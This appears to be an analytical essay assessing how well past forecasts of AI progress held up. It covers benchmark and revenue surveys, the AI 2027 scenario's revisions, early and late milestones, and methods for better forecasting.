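| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
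|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
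| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. On Cybench, the worst miss, several forecasters set the trend aside and reasoned that the test was hard, or that companies would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. Their forecasts would probably have been more accurate if they had extended the trend.

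Many forecasters underestimated revenue because they assumed it would double or triple in a year, as it had before. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, still gives only $19 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. Their largest overestimate was of public concern, which had little past trend to extrapolate.

Cotra finished third of the 421, so a very good forecaster of 2025 was overtaken within weeks in 2026.

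The measure may also become less meaningful as it grows. Cotra points out that a year-long project usually consists of many shorter jobs, while a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide. If that is right, models that can consistently finish 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by splitting up the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone has to plan the division and keep the whole project in mind. But if a forecaster assumed that a milestone required 2,000-hour tasks and 80-hour tasks were enough, the threshold would be 4.6 doublings too high. At seven months per doubling, the forecast date would be 32 months too late.

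### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027, with enough intermediate numbers for readers to check the forecast against events. *AI 2027* combines trends in compute and time horizons with a good deal of judgment.

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Time horizons were either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve is used, because the graph published with the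 scenario contained an error.

In August 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also listed clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies' projects into one national effort, and the survey they had chosen to track public attention showed no rise, neither of which anyone could have predicted from a curve of AI capability.

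The authors' dates have moved much more than the grades. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates. The "automated coder" is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The "superhuman AI researcher", a harder milestone, is an AI good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

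| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Based on METR's newer data, both men concluded that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because he was impressed by Opus 4.6. This cut equals 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and could not have been derived from data on the growth rate.

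METR's report on Anthropic prompted most of the November change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. In February they had graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule.

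Lifland's changing views show the risk of judging a forecast too soon. The original model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he had moved his own to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but by November he expected a stronger system in 2027. That would make his adjustment a mistake, though the new date could prove just as wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and adds that with exponential growth, small differences in acceleration can move the date dramatically.

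### Milestones that came early

In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of school math competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected roughly 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had forecast.

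The forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, were further off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, when an AI would win gold. The median specialist said 2030 and gave an 8.6% chance of gold by 2025. The median superforecaster said 2035 and gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

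The institute got a similar result in biology. Over the winter of 2024–25, it asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025. Experts have also overestimated what people could do with AI in the laboratory. The panel for Active Site's laboratory trial expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did.

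Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, rose faster still. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. In March there was no trend to extend, so a forecaster would have had to look at the earlier ARC tests, where scores had also jumped after a slow start.

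Progress in research mathematics surprised people most. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. The most solved in any earlier year was four, but 32 were solved in six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Here a fitted curve did exist, and it failed completely. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the time to a proof closely followed exponential decay, with a half-life of about 100 years. On that curve, the share of problems solved in half a year is

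1 − 2^(−0.5/100) = 0.35%,

or about a third of one problem in 100. The actual number was some 90 times higher. AI Impacts warned of biases in its list, but no plausible correction is that large. The curve described how fast human mathematicians solve problems, and by 2026 they were no longer the only ones solving them.

Individual forecasters did little better with single problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week before, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

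Some mathematicians correctly predicted the direction of AI progress in mathematics. In late 2025, Terence Tao told a reporter for Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures "in the next few years", and that a few of the ones it solved might be high-profile. Timothy Gowers had predicted in 2000 that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Gowers's window was too wide to plan around, while Tao's was narrow enough to be useful, though still somewhat cautious.

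Neither forecast specified which problems would be solved. OpenAI gave its models about 4,000 problems and announced results on 372 of them, or 9%, in October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Someone who knew these results were coming but picked a problem at random from the list would still have had only about a one-in-eleven chance of picking one of the 372. The failures might have helped forecasters improve those odds, but OpenAI did not publish them.

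### Milestones that came late

In December 2015, Elon Musk said that Tesla would reach complete autonomy in about two years. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that almost every year since, he has promised it within a year or so. Other companies made the same mistake. In 2016, Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in ride-hailing service by 2021, and in 2022 it gave up on the company developing them.

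Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that month that, across 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

But on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. It also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month.

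Driverless cars became available to some people in Phoenix in 2020 and in several other cities a few years later, but they are not yet available for a trip across the country. A car can be much safer than a person on average and still handle roadworks badly. Musk and Ford treated a car that drives well most of the time as nearly finished, but most of the remaining work was in handling rare situations. If a car goes 1,000 miles between failures and needs to go 100,000, that distance must double 6.6 times, which would take 11 years at the 20-month doubling time METR found for Tesla's system.

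Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast was close if read narrowly. In January 2020, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in archived mammograms.

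Evidence from real screening took another six years. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but chance could explain that difference. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the work of reading the images by 44%.

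The trial is good evidence that AI can assist radiologists, but it did not test AI working without them. Hinton's advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read images well. Radiologists do more than read images, however. They consult other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and cheaper image reading can lead hospitals to order more scans. A student who took his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of strong demand. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

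### Were these failures of trend extrapolation?

Mostly they were not. The table gives the basis of each forecast and expresses the errors in time where possible.

| Forecast | Made | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Fitted trend, raised by judgment | About 7 months early |
| 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | Early 2025 | Judgment about reinforcement learning | About 6 months late |
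| 52% on MATH in 2025 | 2021 | Judgment of paid forecasters | 3 years early |
| Olympiad gold in 2030 or 2035 | 2022 | Judgment of two panels | 5 or 10 years early |
| Top virologists matched after 2030 | Winter 2024–25 | Judgment of experts | At least 5 years early |
| Riemann hypothesis proved in 2035 | November 2026 | Judgment of forecasters | About 9 years early |
| A third of one top-100 problem solved in six months | Curve from 2014–20 data | Fitted past rate | 32 solved |
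| Full autonomy for Teslas around the end of 2017 | 2015 | Judgment of a company head | Years late |
| AI better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 | 2016 | Judgment of a scientist | On time for archived images, not for the whole job |

Forecasts of the horizon missed by months, while forecasts of milestones mostly missed by years. The two sets of errors aren't directly comparable, because the horizon forecasts looked about a year ahead and most of the milestone forecasts looked further. Comparing them also doesn't test trends against judgment, since almost nobody who dated a milestone used a fitted trend, usually because there was no trend to fit. The famous mistakes of Musk and Hinton are therefore evidence about confident experts and don't show that extending a curve would have done worse.

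The cases are also unrepresentative, because people remember the striking ones. Complete records are more mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, but it is much better than the run of failures in the table.

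Another problem with long-dated forecasts is that they can be proved too slow at any time before the forecast date, but can't be proved too fast until that date. Suppose that in 2022 forecasters dated 100 milestones to 2035, and that half will come earlier and half later. By the end of 2026, some of the forecasts would have been proved too slow, but none could have been proved too fast. This must account for some of the recent impression that forecasters always underestimate AI, although it can't explain why so many milestones came so early.

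Many forecasts are still undecided. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It counts three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as wrong, the claim that openly released models would fade away. The scorecard also states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to move the threshold later.

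A forecast's wording can leave it unresolved even after its date has passed. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI, of the kind Amodei had described, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define what would count before explaining why Greenblatt was sceptical. By early December 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis but still could not write a research article to Epoch AI's standard. People could accept both facts and still dispute whether Anthropic was right.

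### Choosing an indicator close to the milestone

Forecasters can reduce the threshold problem by extrapolating a measure closer to what they want to predict. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did this in August. They had been using time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, but they did not know what time horizon it would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

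An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extend the uplift minus 1:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These put the threshold 21 months away, in May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the figure from their full model, adds less than four months. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less here than it did for time horizons, where Kokotajlo had just changed his threshold by a factor of three.

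The hard part is then measuring the present value, which nobody can do well. The table uses Kokotajlo's threshold and doubling time and varies only the present value.

| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on a METR study | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

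METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might not let them use it. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much their company's product helps. The indicator is better than time horizon, but better measurements are a higher priority for now than a better formula.

### Using several trends, and dating each obstacle

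A forecaster can also extend several measures and compare the dates. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he became somewhat more confident. Three months later, METR reported results that none of the three versions had predicted. The methods were less independent than they seemed, because each fed into the same model and used one person's guesses. The authors acknowledge that they may have unintentionally chosen those guesses to confirm what they already believed.

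The November update compares even more methods, and its estimates for the superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027, using the full model adjusted to fit METR's finding, to mid-2028, using a simple extension of the uplift that staff report. Several of these estimates use about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. If its recent progress was unusual, those estimates are all wrong in the same direction. Methods that use different evidence, such as success rates on delegated work at OpenAI and at Google, would add more than another extrapolation from the same data.

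Dating each obstacle separately also shows where a forecast went wrong. In a 2025 post, Greenblatt assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days and expected models to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He then allowed around two more years for AI to automate research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half for the rest of AI research. The stages add up to roughly 2032, close to his overall estimate of a 45% chance by the start of 2033. When horizons grew faster than he had assumed, he could shorten the first stage without changing the other two.

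Hinton's forecast would also have been better split into separate dates for accuracy on archived images, a large trial, and hospitals hiring fewer radiologists. The first date would have been right, and students could have seen that hiring was a separate question. A list for driverless cars might include separate dates for city streets, freeways, snow, and permission from each state.

### Ranges, conditions and panels

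A range is only useful if outcomes fall inside it about as often as the forecaster says. The usual formula for a range's width assumes that growth will follow its past pattern, so people who have seen their models fail often widen the range by hand. In August, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and used 60% and 80% instead.

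Scoring rules reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities. The simplest, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For olympiad gold by 2025, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% scores 0.84, while someone who shrugged and gave 50% gets 0.25. One event proves little, because a person who always says 50% will do badly over many questions. Over dozens of questions, though, the average score separates good forecasters from lucky ones. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has too few resolved questions for this, which is a reason to ask about smaller milestones that come due sooner.

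Forecasts also depend on what people do in response. Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the condition that companies go as fast as technically feasible. This separates a claim about technology from a guess about politics, which matters now that labs are discussing limits. But if the labs slow down, nobody will learn whether the date was right. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how the date would change under different policies, so that a government can see how its choices would affect it.

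They also recommend triggers, which are observations that should make planners reconsider, whatever the date. One example is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks without help. A trigger doesn't need a date, but it still needs careful wording. By March 2026, Cotra could already point to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the instructions unusually precise, so two planners could disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

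When no trend exists, forecasters usually turn to panels of experts instead. Rewording the same question can shift the experts' long-range dates by 10 to 15 years. In one large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey conducted one year before.

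The 421 forecasters did better because they had a clear question, a recent value to start from and only a year to predict. An organisation that wants to know when AI will run a biology laboratory could ask a panel to forecast next year's results on several specific tasks, score the forecasts, and give the most accurate forecasters more weight the following year. If the panel's one-year forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the organisation can adjust the later dates before anyone relies on them.
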